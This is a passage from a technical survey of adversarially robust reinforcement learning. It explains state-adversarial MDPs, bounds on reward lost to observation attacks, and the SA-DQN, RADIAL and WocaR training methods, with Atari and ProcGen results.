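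The table also includes two policies that are not in the original example. They also ignore the observation, but stay with probability 0.9 or 0.99. Their values follow from the same rules.

| Policy | Value from states 1, 2 and 3 without an attack | Value from states 1, 2 and 3 under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
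| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8, 85.1, 71.1 | 42.8, 85.1, 71.1 |

Robustness and natural reward conflict in this example. Only the policy in the top row has a value of 100 from every state without an attack, and its value under attack is 0. Any policy that still earns some reward from every state under attack therefore has a value below 100 from at least one state without an attack.

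### Why no policy is best from every state

An optimal robust policy would do at least as well as every other policy from every state, with each policy facing its own strongest adversary. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy. In this environment, an optimal robust policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, which requires staying at every step. Since the adversary can show state 2 as any of the three states, the agent would have to stay whatever it sees. It would then earn nothing from state 1, where the equal-probability policy earns 50, so no optimal robust policy exists.

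The example also shows that randomness can help. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one in every state. Under attack, the equal-probability policy earns 50 from its worst state, compared with 33.0 for "always move" and 0 for the other deterministic policies. It is also better than all of them from state 1. But "always stay" earns twice as much from states 2 and 3, so the random policy is better only if the agent may start in state 1 or if policies are judged by their worst state.

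The optimum can be missing because one policy is required to be best from every state at once. If the agent always starts in state 1, a best memoryless policy does exist, and it stays about 90% of the time. Atari tables report the average reward from the start of the game, so a policy doesn't have to be best from every state to score well in them. Finding a good robust policy is still hard. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that computing the best defence is NP-hard in general, even approximately, when attackers can change observations.

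Related results are older than the SA-MDP. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that when two states look the same to an agent without memory, a stochastic policy can be arbitrarily better than every deterministic one. They also gave an environment in which no fixed policy maximises the value of every observation. In their setting the environment determines which states look alike, whereas in an SA-MDP an adversary chooses which states to confuse. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) extends the non-existence result to several agents acting together.

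Memory can help an agent whose observations are under attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested this in a small grid with one target and several traps, where the adversary could show the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells. The policy that was best without an attack repeatedly hit a trap, while a policy that used past observations and actions could cope with the same adversary. In the three-state example, such a memory doesn't remove the conflict, because the adversary can show the same state at every step, so the history doesn't reveal where the agent began. An agent that also saw its rewards could stay once, move once if staying earned nothing, and then stay for good. This strategy is worth 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two.

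### When a conflict can arise

The three-state example proves that robustness and natural reward can conflict, but not how often they do. The conflict depends on the adversary being able to make states that need different actions look identical. If it could only swap states 2 and 3, where the right action is the same, the best policy would keep its 100 in every state. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a version of the model with this restriction, in which no allowed perturbation may change the optimal action. Li and colleagues had argued in 2024 that real tasks rarely violate this condition.

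An Atari budget of 1/255 gives the attacker far less power than the three-state adversary has. Moving the ball in Pong changes some pixels by many grey levels, so an attacker can't turn an image of a high ball into an image of a low one, and a good enough network could in principle still tell the two apart. When such an attack succeeds, it is probably because the network reacts to tiny changes that carry no information about the game.

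Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish this weakness of the network from a weakness of the policy itself. The agent in their grid used an exact table instead of a neural network, and it failed because its policy ignored possible errors in its position. They thought the network was probably the main problem in Atari games. In robot control, where the inputs are a few positions and velocities, an attack budget may cover states that need different actions, so a conflict between robustness and reward is more plausible there. The three-state example does not settle either case, so experiments are needed.

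### Bounding the loss from an attack

Although an optimal robust policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues could limit how much any given policy loses to an attack. Their bound uses the total variation distance D_TV, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If an agent chooses "up" with probability 0.7 and "down" with 0.3 on the true image, and an attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. The theorem is:

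max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and s̃ in B(s) of D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | s̃) )

V(s) is the policy's value without an attack, and α is a constant that depends only on the rewards and the discount factor. If no allowed perturbation can shift the action probabilities much in any state, no adversary can reduce the reward much.

The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy, one that responds to each true state s as the original responds to ν(s). The loss is then a difference between two ordinary policies, which Achiam and colleagues had already bounded. Their bound has one term for the change in the rewards the agent's actions earn and another for the change in the states they lead to.

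The constant in the 2020 paper was α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|, where max|R| is the largest absolute reward for a single step. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that this is wrong. The reward term was missing a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which it needs because the differences in reward add up over all future steps. The corrected constant is:

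α = 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this raises α by 1%, from 19,802 to 20,000. Andam and colleagues call the error minor, but the original inequality can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until it takes a bad action, then gets −1 at that step and every later one. If an attack raises the probability of the bad action from zero to one in a million, the agent loses 0.019998 in value, which is more than the original bound of 0.019802 but within the corrected bound of 0.02.

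*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) had meanwhile used the old constant in a proof that deleting weights from a network can only tighten a bound of this kind. The correction doesn't affect that conclusion, since the same constant multiplies the bound before and after the deletion. However, a tighter bound doesn't guarantee that the agent earns more reward under attack.

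The bound is also very loose. In the three-state example no policy can lose more than 100, so with α = 20,000 the bound is informative only when the largest shift is below 0.005, or half a percentage point. For a DQN agent, the shift is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The bound is therefore useless if an attack can change the action in even one state, including a state where the change would hardly matter.

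### From the bound to a smoothness penalty

The bound is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. It suggests adding a penalty to the ordinary loss that grows when nearby observations lead to different actions:

total loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over s̃ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | s̃) )

Here κ sets the weight of the penalty and D is some measure of distance. The maximum over s̃ is the inner maximisation.

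The form of D depends on the algorithm. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced total variation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how distributions differ, because it is easier to compute and D_TV is never more than √(D_KL/2). A PPO agent for a robot chooses from a bell curve whose width σ does not depend on the state, so for a one-dimensional action the KL divergence is (μ(s̃) − μ(s))²/(2σ²), where μ is the centre of the curve. Penalising it limits how far the centre moves. DDPG chooses actions without randomness, so they imagined adding a little noise and penalised the distance between the actions chosen at s and s̃. For DQN, they penalised margins below a small positive constant.

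Training also replaces the worst state in the theorem with a sum over the states the agent visits. The original bound doesn't cover this sum, because an attack could lead the agent to a state that training never reached. Andam and colleagues partly addressed this by proving a version of the bound that uses the average shift over the states the unattacked agent visits. They also use such bounds to adjust κ during training.

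The penalty controls only the gap between natural and robust reward. A policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero, but it may perform very badly, as "always stay" does from state 1. The ordinary loss has to keep the agent good at its task, and κ sets the trade-off between that performance and smoothness. The penalty also treats all shifts in action alike, whether or not they affect the score, so it can reduce natural reward even in an environment where a policy could be both robust and optimal.

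## 2020: SA-DQN and the four-game comparison

Zhang and colleagues applied their smoothness penalty to DQN and called the result SA-DQN, for state-adversarial DQN. They tested it on four Atari games, and later papers reused the games, the attack and the perturbation budget.

### The penalty, term by term

For a DQN agent, the total variation distance in the SA-MDP bound is always either 0 or 1. Training cannot reduce such a quantity by gradient steps, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves it where it was. Zhang and colleagues penalised the Q-values instead:

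G(s) = max over s̃ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a*) ]

penalty(s) = max( G(s), −c )

Here a* is the action the network prefers on the true image s, and B(s) is the set of images within the attacker's budget. G(s) is the biggest lead an attacker can give any other action over a*. If G(s) is positive, some image in B(s) changes the agent's action. If G(s) is −0.3, a* stays ahead by at least 0.3 for every image in B(s).

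The small positive constant c is the margin of safety. Without it, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing the other Q-values ever further down. Once a* leads by at least c on every allowed image, the penalty stays at −c and its gradient is zero. Adding c to the penalty changes no gradient and gives the more familiar form of a hinge loss, max(0, G(s) + c). This is zero in safe states and positive when another action comes within c of a* or overtakes it. With c = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, it works as follows:

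| Best rival action on the worst allowed image | G(s) | Hinge loss | Can the attacker change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 below a* | −1.2 | 0 | No |
| 0.3 below a* | −0.3 | 0.2 | No, but the lead is too small |
| 0.4 above a* | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |

For each stored move in a training batch, the full loss is the ordinary DQN loss plus κ times this penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried κ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

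The agent plays on clean images throughout, unlike in Behzadan and Munir's adversarial training. The Bellman targets also come from clean images, and perturbed images appear only in the penalty.

SA-DQN applies the penalty to the Q-network itself, whereas RS-DQN kept robust training in a separate student network. This can make the Q-values less accurate. If "up" is really worth 2.0 and "stay" 1.9, then with c = 0.5 the hinge loss is at least 0.4 even without an attack, so the penalty pushes the two estimates apart while the ordinary loss pulls them back together. A small κ limits the distortion, but the distorted values also enter later Bellman targets. The penalty can also reinforce mistakes, since a* is the action the network currently ranks highest, even if another action is better.

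### Two ways to compute it

Each update needs a value for G(s), the inner maximisation for DQN. SA-DQN has one version for each of the two approaches to solving it.

The PGD solver puts the biggest lead it finds into the penalty, and this value is at most G(s).

For each action a other than a*, the convex version computes a number u_a(s) that satisfies

Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a*) ≤ u_a(s) for every s̃ in B(s)

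and uses the largest u_a(s) in place of G(s). This is the lower limit on the margin with its sign reversed, and it comes from the combination of an IBP forward pass and a backward pass. It is at least G(s).

The convex version can therefore overestimate G(s), while the PGD version can underestimate it. With c = 0.5 again, a state where G(s) is −0.6 is one where a* is safe by more than c. If a loose bound gives 0.3 there, the convex version has a hinge loss of 0.8, and training keeps changing weights that needed no change. In a state where G(s) is 0.1, an attacker can change the action. If PGD finds only −0.6 there, the hinge loss is zero and training leaves the weakness in place.

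Both versions train for 6 million frames in three stages:

1. For the first 1.5 million frames, the network trains as an ordinary DQN without the penalty.
2. Over the next 4 million frames, the penalty is active and its budget ε rises from 0 to 1/255.
3. For the last 0.5 million frames, ε stays at 1/255.

The first stage lets the agent learn some sensible preferences before the penalty starts to protect them. Raising the budget slowly matters most for the convex version, because the bounds are very wide on a network that has not trained with them, and at the full budget the resulting penalty could outweigh the ordinary loss.

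On a single graphics card, ordinary DQN took about 15 hours to train per game, SA-DQN with the gradient search about 40, and the convex version about 50. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped at 6 million frames, while most DQN papers use 20 million, and warned that this might make their natural rewards lower than those in other papers.

### The protocol

The four games are Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, all of which Fischer and colleagues had used in their experiments. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. In BankHeist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. In RoadRunner, a bird collects seeds while a coyote chases it, and scores reach the tens of thousands.

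The test works like this:

- The agent sees one frame at a time, with pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, and its weights are frozen.
- The attacker perturbs every frame with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.
- The attack is ten-step untargeted PGD, with a step size of a tenth of the budget. "Untargeted" means that the attack tries to dislodge the preferred action and does not aim for any particular replacement.
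- The reported reward is the average over 50 episodes, once with no attack and once under the attack.
- The action certification rate (ACR) uses the same budget.

The test attack and the PGD solver have slightly different objectives. The solver searches for the largest lead another action can have over a*. Sun and colleagues note that the attack is the 2017 MinBest attack with more gradient steps, so it does not take into account how bad the replacement action is.

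Sun and colleagues also point out that the set-up is simpler than the usual Atari one. SA-DQN agents see one frame instead of the usual four stacked frames, so an attacker has a quarter as many pixels to change. They also choose among only six actions, or four in Pong, while the full games offer up to 18. Both differences make robust training easier, so success here doesn't guarantee success in the standard games.

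Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, kept the four games, the ten-step attack and ACR "to have a fair comparison". They suspected that earlier researchers had chosen these games because they are easy for Q-learning agents. They averaged over 20 episodes and printed the standard error after each score, whereas Zhang and colleagues had printed the standard deviation. The "±" values in the two tables are therefore not directly comparable: a standard deviation of 7,000 over 50 episodes corresponds to a standard error of about 1,000. In 2024, Li and colleagues also kept the games, the attack and ACR, and reused SA-DQN's training settings for the PGD version of their method.

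### The original results

The table gives the average and standard deviation over 50 episodes. "Adversarial training" is Behzadan and Munir's method with half of the frames attacked.

| Game | Agent | Natural reward | Reward under ten-step PGD, ε = 1/255 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Vanilla DQN | 21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| Pong | Adversarial training | 10.1 ± 6.6 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | 0 |
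| Pong | SA-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN (convex) | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | Vanilla DQN | 34.0 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| Freeway | Adversarial training | 25.4 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN (PGD) | 33.9 ± 0.4 | 23.7 ± 2.3 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN (convex) | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | Vanilla DQN | 1,308 ± 24 | 56 ± 21 | 0 |
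| BankHeist | Adversarial training | 1,126 ± 71 | 9 ± 14 | 0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN (PGD) | 1,245 ± 15 | 1,006 ± 226 | 0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN (convex) | 1,235 ± 10 | 1,232 ± 16 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | Vanilla DQN | 45,534 ± 7,066 | 0 ± 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | Adversarial training | 22,944 ± 6,533 | 14 ± 35 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN (PGD) | 34,032 ± 3,845 | 20,402 ± 7,551 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN (convex) | 44,638 ± 7,367 | 44,732 ± 8,060 | 0.475 |

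Both versions of SA-DQN kept far more reward under attack than the vanilla agents. The PGD-trained agents were still vulnerable outside Pong, losing 30% of their natural reward in Freeway, 19% in BankHeist and 40% in RoadRunner, while the convex-trained agents lost almost nothing.

In RoadRunner, the convex-trained agent's average was 94 points higher under attack than without one. The standard error of each average is above 1,000, so this difference is noise. An attack can also raise a score by accident, because the action it causes the agent to take may be better than the original one. Oikarinen and colleagues gave this explanation for small gains under attack in Freeway.

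The vanilla BankHeist agent's reward fell from 56 under the 10-step attack to 31 under the 50-step attack, so ten steps had not been enough to find the worst perturbations there. The longer attack did no extra damage to the convex-trained agents. The table has no 50-step result for the PGD-trained agents, where it would have been most useful, since training with a short gradient search could leave weaknesses that a longer search would find.

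The standard deviations show how much scores vary between episodes, but not how much they vary between agents trained the same way from different random seeds. For the simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 11 agents per method to check the variation between agents, but their Atari table doesn't report it.

### What the action certification rate measures

The ACR is the share of steps at which bounds prove that an attack cannot change the agent's action. In the notation above, u_a(s) must be at most 0 for every action a other than a*. The program checks this condition at each step of episodes played without an attack. An ACR of 0.984 in BankHeist thus means that an attacker could change the action in at most 16 of every 1,000 steps in these unattacked episodes.

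All four PGD-trained agents had an ACR of 0, even the Pong agent that won every point under attack. The vanilla Pong agent, which lost every point, also had an ACR of 0. ACR does not distinguish these two agents because it depends on the bounds as well as on the agent's behaviour.

A rough calculation shows why the bounds fail. The Q-network has five layers with weights. If each layer made the intervals ten times wider, a budget of 1/255 at the input would grow to about 392 at the output, far more than any realistic gap between Q-values. If each layer made them only three times wider, it would grow to just under 1. The true change in the Q-values could be tiny in both cases.

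Convex training limits this growth because its penalty includes the bounds. The PGD penalty depends only on the images tried during the search, so PGD training does not limit the growth.

The simulated robots showed the same pattern. For ordinary DDPG agents controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, the bounds on each action spanned an average of 1.39 out of a possible 2, even though Zhang and colleagues used the tighter CROWN method. For the agent trained with a convex relaxation, the bounds spanned 0.06 using IBP, which takes less computation.

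How loose the certification bounds are varies, so a PGD-trained agent can have an ACR above zero. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) lists an ACR of 0.250 for the PGD-trained SA-DQN agent in Freeway, compared with 0 in the original table.

### From certified actions to a certified reward

In Pong and Freeway, the bounds certified every action of the convex-trained agent. They therefore guarantee its rewards of 21 and 30 from the tested starting positions against any attack within the budget.

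Each episode begins from a random start, and Zhang and colleagues could not check every possible one, so this guarantee covers only the starts they tested. They compared this to image classification, where a certificate covers only the images in the test set.

If some steps are uncertified, there is no guarantee for the whole episode. ACR is the proportion of certified steps on the route the agent takes without an attack. If the attacker changes one action, the game moves to states outside that route, where the proportion of certified steps may be much lower. The effect on the score also depends on which steps are uncertified.

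Oikarinen and colleagues calculated a greedy worst-case reward by taking the worst action that the bounds leave open at each step. The results differed sharply between games. In BankHeist, their SA-DQN agent had an ACR of 0.976 and a greedy worst-case reward of 1,197, close to its natural reward of 1,238. In RoadRunner, the ACR was 0.602 and the greedy worst-case reward was 0, although the agent scored 44,300 under ten-step PGD. The bounds may have left open some actions that no real perturbation could trigger, so 0 is probably too pessimistic. But 44,300 was too optimistic, since Sun and colleagues later found an attack with the same budget that lowered the released RoadRunner agent's reward from 46,440 to 38,652. None of their attacks made a noticeable difference in BankHeist.

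Guarantees for the total reward have since become a separate research topic, for example in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

### The cost in natural reward

The table below shows the percentage of vanilla DQN's natural reward that each version of SA-DQN lost.

| Game | PGD solver | Convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0% | 0% |
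| Freeway | 0.3% | 11.8% |
| BankHeist | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| RoadRunner | 25.3% | 2.0% |

The natural reward lost to robust training varied by game and solver. In Pong, both the PGD and convex versions reached the maximum score, and in BankHeist both lost about 5% of the reward. The convex version lost more than the PGD version in Freeway but less in RoadRunner, where its 2% loss is within the noise between episodes.

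On Freeway, as expected, convex training reduced natural reward more than PGD training did, and the convex-trained agent lost four crossings per episode. The PGD-trained agent earns 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 under a ten-step PGD attack, while the convex-trained agent earns 30.0 in both cases. The PGD-trained agent therefore does better on average if fewer than about 38% of episodes are attacked. A stronger attack would lower that threshold.

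On RoadRunner, the PGD agent earned about 11,500 points less than the vanilla one, even though the PGD solver should distort the agent's play less than the convex relaxation does, because it only accounts for perturbations that exist. The gap is too large to come from variation between episodes. It could come from variation between training runs, which the table doesn't measure, or from a perturbation search that gives the network a new and inconsistent target at each update. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

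In RoadRunner, SA-DQN and the vanilla agent also had different update intervals for the target network, the delayed copy of the Q-network that DQN uses to compute its Bellman targets. Zhang and colleagues updated it every 2,000 steps in all their experiments except SA-DQN on RoadRunner, where they used 32,000 steps because the short training then converged better. If the longer interval would also have helped the vanilla agent, robustness reduces natural reward in RoadRunner by more than the table shows for both solvers.

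The penalty does not always reduce natural reward. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, the same kind of penalty raised it. Zhang and colleagues observed on the robots that a larger κ, which sets the strength of the penalty, gives tighter guarantees but a worse agent. Each Atari result therefore reflects one choice of κ, and a different value could have produced a different balance between natural and robust reward in the same game.

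## 2021 to 2022: RADIAL and WocaR train on certified output bounds

The SA-DQN penalty requires the preferred action to lead by the same margin in every state, even where another action is almost as good. Two later methods also train on certified bounds, but they use the agent's value estimates to give more weight to mistakes that would lose more reward. Oikarinen and colleagues presented RADIAL (robust adversarial loss) at NeurIPS in 2021. WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) followed in 2022 and also estimates the reward an agent would still earn if an attacker interfered at every later step.

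### The RADIAL loss

RADIAL trains on a weighted average of two losses:

total loss = κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_adv

L_ordinary is the usual loss on clean observations, and L_adv is computed from output bounds over all observations within the budget. The weight κ is chosen before training and lies between 0 and 1. A larger κ favours ordinary performance, whereas in SA-DQN a larger κ favours robustness.

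For the Atari DQN agents, Oikarinen and colleagues used κ = 0.8, which gives the adversarial loss a quarter of the weight of the ordinary loss. They tried six values between 0.5 and 0.98, picked the one that did best in Pong, and used it for the other games too. Pong is a poor game for choosing κ, because robust agents reach the maximum score there without losing natural reward.

They proposed two ways to build L_adv. One takes the ordinary DQN loss, a squared difference between a Q-value and its Bellman target, and computes an upper limit on the value it could reach under attack. The other compares the bounds of different actions, and the main Atari results come from this version. For each stored move, in which the agent took action a in state s, it works as follows:

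1. Use IBP to compute a lower limit and an upper limit on the Q-value of every action, over all images within the budget.
2. For each rival action y, compute the gap, which is Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) on the clean image, or 0 if y has the higher value.
3. Compute the overlap, which is the upper limit of y minus the lower limit of a, plus half the gap. If the result is negative, the overlap is 0.
4. Multiply each rival's gap by its overlap and add up the products.

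Suppose the agent chose "up" in Pong. Its Q-values are 2.0 for "up", 1.9 for "stay" and −1.0 for "down", and IBP gives bounds of ±1.0 around each value. The lower bound for "up" is then 1.0.

| Rival | Gap | Upper limit | Overlap | Gap × overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 − 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.95 | 0.195 |
| Down | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 − 1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 |

The adversarial loss is 1.695, and "down" accounts for almost 90% of it. The bounds cannot rule out a switch to "stay", but the agent would lose only 0.1 by making it. The bounds rule out a switch to "down" by a margin of 1.0. RADIAL requires a margin of half the gap, here 1.5, so training keeps pushing the two intervals apart.

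RADIAL makes its margin proportional to the gap between the actions' Q-values, which avoids the distortion that SA-DQN's fixed margin causes when two actions are almost equally good. With a perturbation budget of zero, each interval shrinks to a single point and every overlap is 0, so RADIAL does not distort accurate Q-values. Oikarinen and colleagues compared an SA-DQN agent's Q-values with the discounted reward it then collected in a Freeway episode and found that the Q-values were consistently too high.

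Natural reward depended heavily on the factor of one half. In RoadRunner, it was 44,495 with a half, 20,385 with a quarter and 4,870 with three quarters. The agent trained with three quarters also scored exactly 4,870 at every attack budget, and the one trained with the same factor in BankHeist always scored 896. Oikarinen and colleagues think these agents collapsed to some simple policy. Such a policy is perfectly robust but does not perform very well, like "always stay" in the three-state example.

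The loss also depends on how the network currently ranks the actions. If the stored action has the lowest Q-value, all its gaps are 0 and so is the loss. Like the SA-DQN penalty, the loss can protect a poor action that the network wrongly ranks first. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* later raised this objection.

### The PPO version

The overlap formula needs a separate output for each action, so it does not suit robots with continuous actions. For PPO, RADIAL instead puts an upper bound on the ordinary loss. As Andam and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the new probability of each action with the least favourable one that the bounds allow. This is the lowest possible probability if the action's advantage A is positive, meaning it turned out better than average, and the highest if A is negative. The usual clipped PPO formula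 then gives a loss at least as high as any allowed perturbation could cause. Training reduces this loss by narrowing the bounds or by making good actions more likely.

### Atari results beyond the training budget

Oikarinen and colleagues started from the vanilla DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released and trained them with RADIAL for another 4.5 million steps, raising the perturbation budget from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million. They then tested the agents under PGD at budgets of up to 5/255, five times the largest used in training.

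| Game | Natural reward | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |

At 3/255, the reward was still 1,348 in BankHeist and 39,560 in RoadRunner. The largest difference from SA-DQN was at 5/255 in RoadRunner, where the SA-DQN agent scored only 3,350. Both methods lose almost no reward to PGD at 1/255, so results at that perturbation size no longer distinguish between them.

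In Freeway, RADIAL's natural reward was 33.2, compared with 30.0 for the convex version of SA-DQN and 34.0 for an undefended agent. Most of SA-DQN's drop in natural reward was therefore unnecessary for robustness to PGD at this budget.

On BankHeist, RADIAL scored higher than the undefended agent in ordinary play, 1,349.5 against 1,308. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because the RADIAL agent trained for 10.5 million steps in total and the undefended agent for 6 million.

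Tighter bounds did not always improve RADIAL's results. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP, natural reward rose to 34.0 in Freeway but fell to 35,240 in RoadRunner, and reward under attack at 5/255 fell in both games. SA-DQN was more sensitive to the choice of bound, and its BankHeist agent scored 0 even without an attack when trained with IBP alone.

*CROP* (2021) compares methods without using PGD or IBP. It adds random noise to the observations, which allows it to calculate a lower bound on the total reward under attack. RADIAL had the strongest guarantees in Freeway, and SA-DQN had the strongest in Pong.

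### ProcGen: the cost on familiar and unfamiliar levels

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained PPO agents on ProcGen, a set of games with program-generated levels, so researchers can test agents on levels they never saw in training. The RADIAL agents had 2.5 million steps of ordinary training, then 22.5 million steps of robust training, with a final budget of 1/255.

In CoinRun, where the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, the natural rewards were:

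| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 8.31 | 6.65 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 7.12 | 6.66 |

Robust training lowered the agent's reward by 14% on the training levels but did not lower it on new levels. A plausible explanation is that the ordinary agent had partly memorised its training levels, and robust training removed some of this knowledge, which was no use elsewhere. The Atari tables cannot show this effect because each agent is tested on the same game it trained on. Some of the natural reward that robust Atari agents lose may also come from memorisation.

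### Greedy and absolute worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed the greedy worst-case reward (GWC) because the action certification rate doesn't show how much an uncertified step could cost. GWC uses the same bounds but plays the game out:

1. In the current state, compute the lower and upper limits on every action's Q-value.
2. Find the highest lower limit, and keep every action whose upper limit reaches it. The bounds prove that no attacker can trigger the others.
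3. Take the kept action with the lowest Q-value on the clean image.
4. Repeat from the new state until the episode ends, and add up the rewards.

In the Pong example, "up" has the highest lower limit, 1.0. The upper limit is 2.9 for "stay" and 0.0 for "down", so the procedure keeps "up" and "stay" and chooses "stay".

GWC needs only one run through the episode, but it can miss the worst sequence of actions. Suppose two actions remain possible, and the one with the lower Q-value leads to a total reward of 10. The other has a slightly higher Q-value but leads to a state where the attacker can force a total of 0. GWC follows the action with the lower Q-value and returns 10.

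To compute the absolute worst-case reward (AWC), the program repeatedly takes a game off a list of unfinished games, plays each kept action in a separate copy, and puts the copies back on the list. The AWC is the lowest total reward among the finished games. It is a true lower limit on the reward from that starting position, but the number of copies can double at every uncertified step.

Because AWC takes so much computation, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on only the first 80 steps of Freeway. They ran a RADIAL agent 20 times at several budgets and counted how often the chicken was still certain to complete a crossing. They concluded that GWC is a good estimate of the worst possible reward. GWC can never be below AWC, since AWC also tries the route that GWC takes. But they tested how close the two stay with only one agent, in a short stretch of a simple game. Over a full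 episode, the greedy choice has many more chances to miss a route with a lower reward.

GWC and ACR can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent with an ACR of 0.99 may have a lower GWC than one with an ACR of 0.60 if the first agent's few uncertified steps all come just before a car reaches the chicken, while the second's all come when the road is clear. ACR can be a poor guide to reward in practice too. The SA-DQN agent in RoadRunner has a GWC of 0 even though most of its steps are certified.

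GWC is used to test finished agents rather than to train them, because each estimate requires playing new episodes. WocaR-RL learns a similar quantity from moves the agent has already made.

### How WocaR estimates the worst case without an attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, start with the example of an agent that can take two routes home, one close to a bomb and one well away from it. Both routes earn the same reward when there is no attack. A smoothness penalty makes the agent less likely to stray from its route, but a tiny deviation on the dangerous route is still fatal. Robustness therefore depends on where the policy takes the agent as well as on how steady the network's outputs are.

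To measure this, Liang and colleagues define A_adv(s) as the set of actions that an attacker could trigger in state s. The worst-attack value of an action then satisfies a Bellman equation:

Q_wc(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

This is the SA-MDP equation for the strongest adversary, rewritten to take the minimum over the actions the attacker can cause the agent to take instead of the observations it can show. Repeated updates converge to the reward the agent would earn against that adversary.

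Computing A_adv exactly would be too slow, so WocaR uses IBP and keeps the same actions as GWC. These may include actions that no real perturbation can trigger, in which case the equation gives a value below the true worst case.

Suppose a stored move earned no reward and led to the Pong state above, where the bounds rule out every action except "up" and "stay". If their worst-attack values are 1.2 and 0.8 and γ is 0.99, the training target for the move is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. If training narrows the bounds until only "up" remains, the target rises to 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.19. The calculation uses only a stored move and the current network, so no attacker has to play the game.

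A separate network, the worst-attack critic, learns these values. Because it learns from samples, its output is an estimate rather than a certified bound. On two simulated robots, Walker2d and Ant, the estimates followed the same trend during training as the reward under a strong attack, but on a different scale.

### How the estimate enters the loss

WocaR-DQN trains three networks: an ordinary Q-network, the worst-attack critic, and a robust Q-network that chooses the actions. Like RS-DQN, it thus keeps one set of Q-values free of robust training. The robust network's target replaces the usual value of the next state with

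max over a′ of [ (1 − κ_wst) · Q(s′, a′) + κ_wst · Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

so an action must do well both with and without an attack to get a high value. The weight κ_wst is 0 for the first 2 million steps and then rises to 0.5 over the next 4 million. (The published pseudocode attaches the weights the other way round, which would make training start with the worst case alone and contradict this schedule.)

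Liang and colleagues also keep the SA-DQN penalty but multiply it by the state's importance, which they define as the highest Q-value minus the lowest. Lin and colleagues had used a similar measure in 2017 to decide when to attack.

WocaR-PPO adds κ_wst times the worst-attack value to the advantage in the PPO loss. Because a robot's actions are continuous, the method uses 50 gradient steps to search for the worst action within the bounds. This search takes 18% of the training time.

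### WocaR's Atari results

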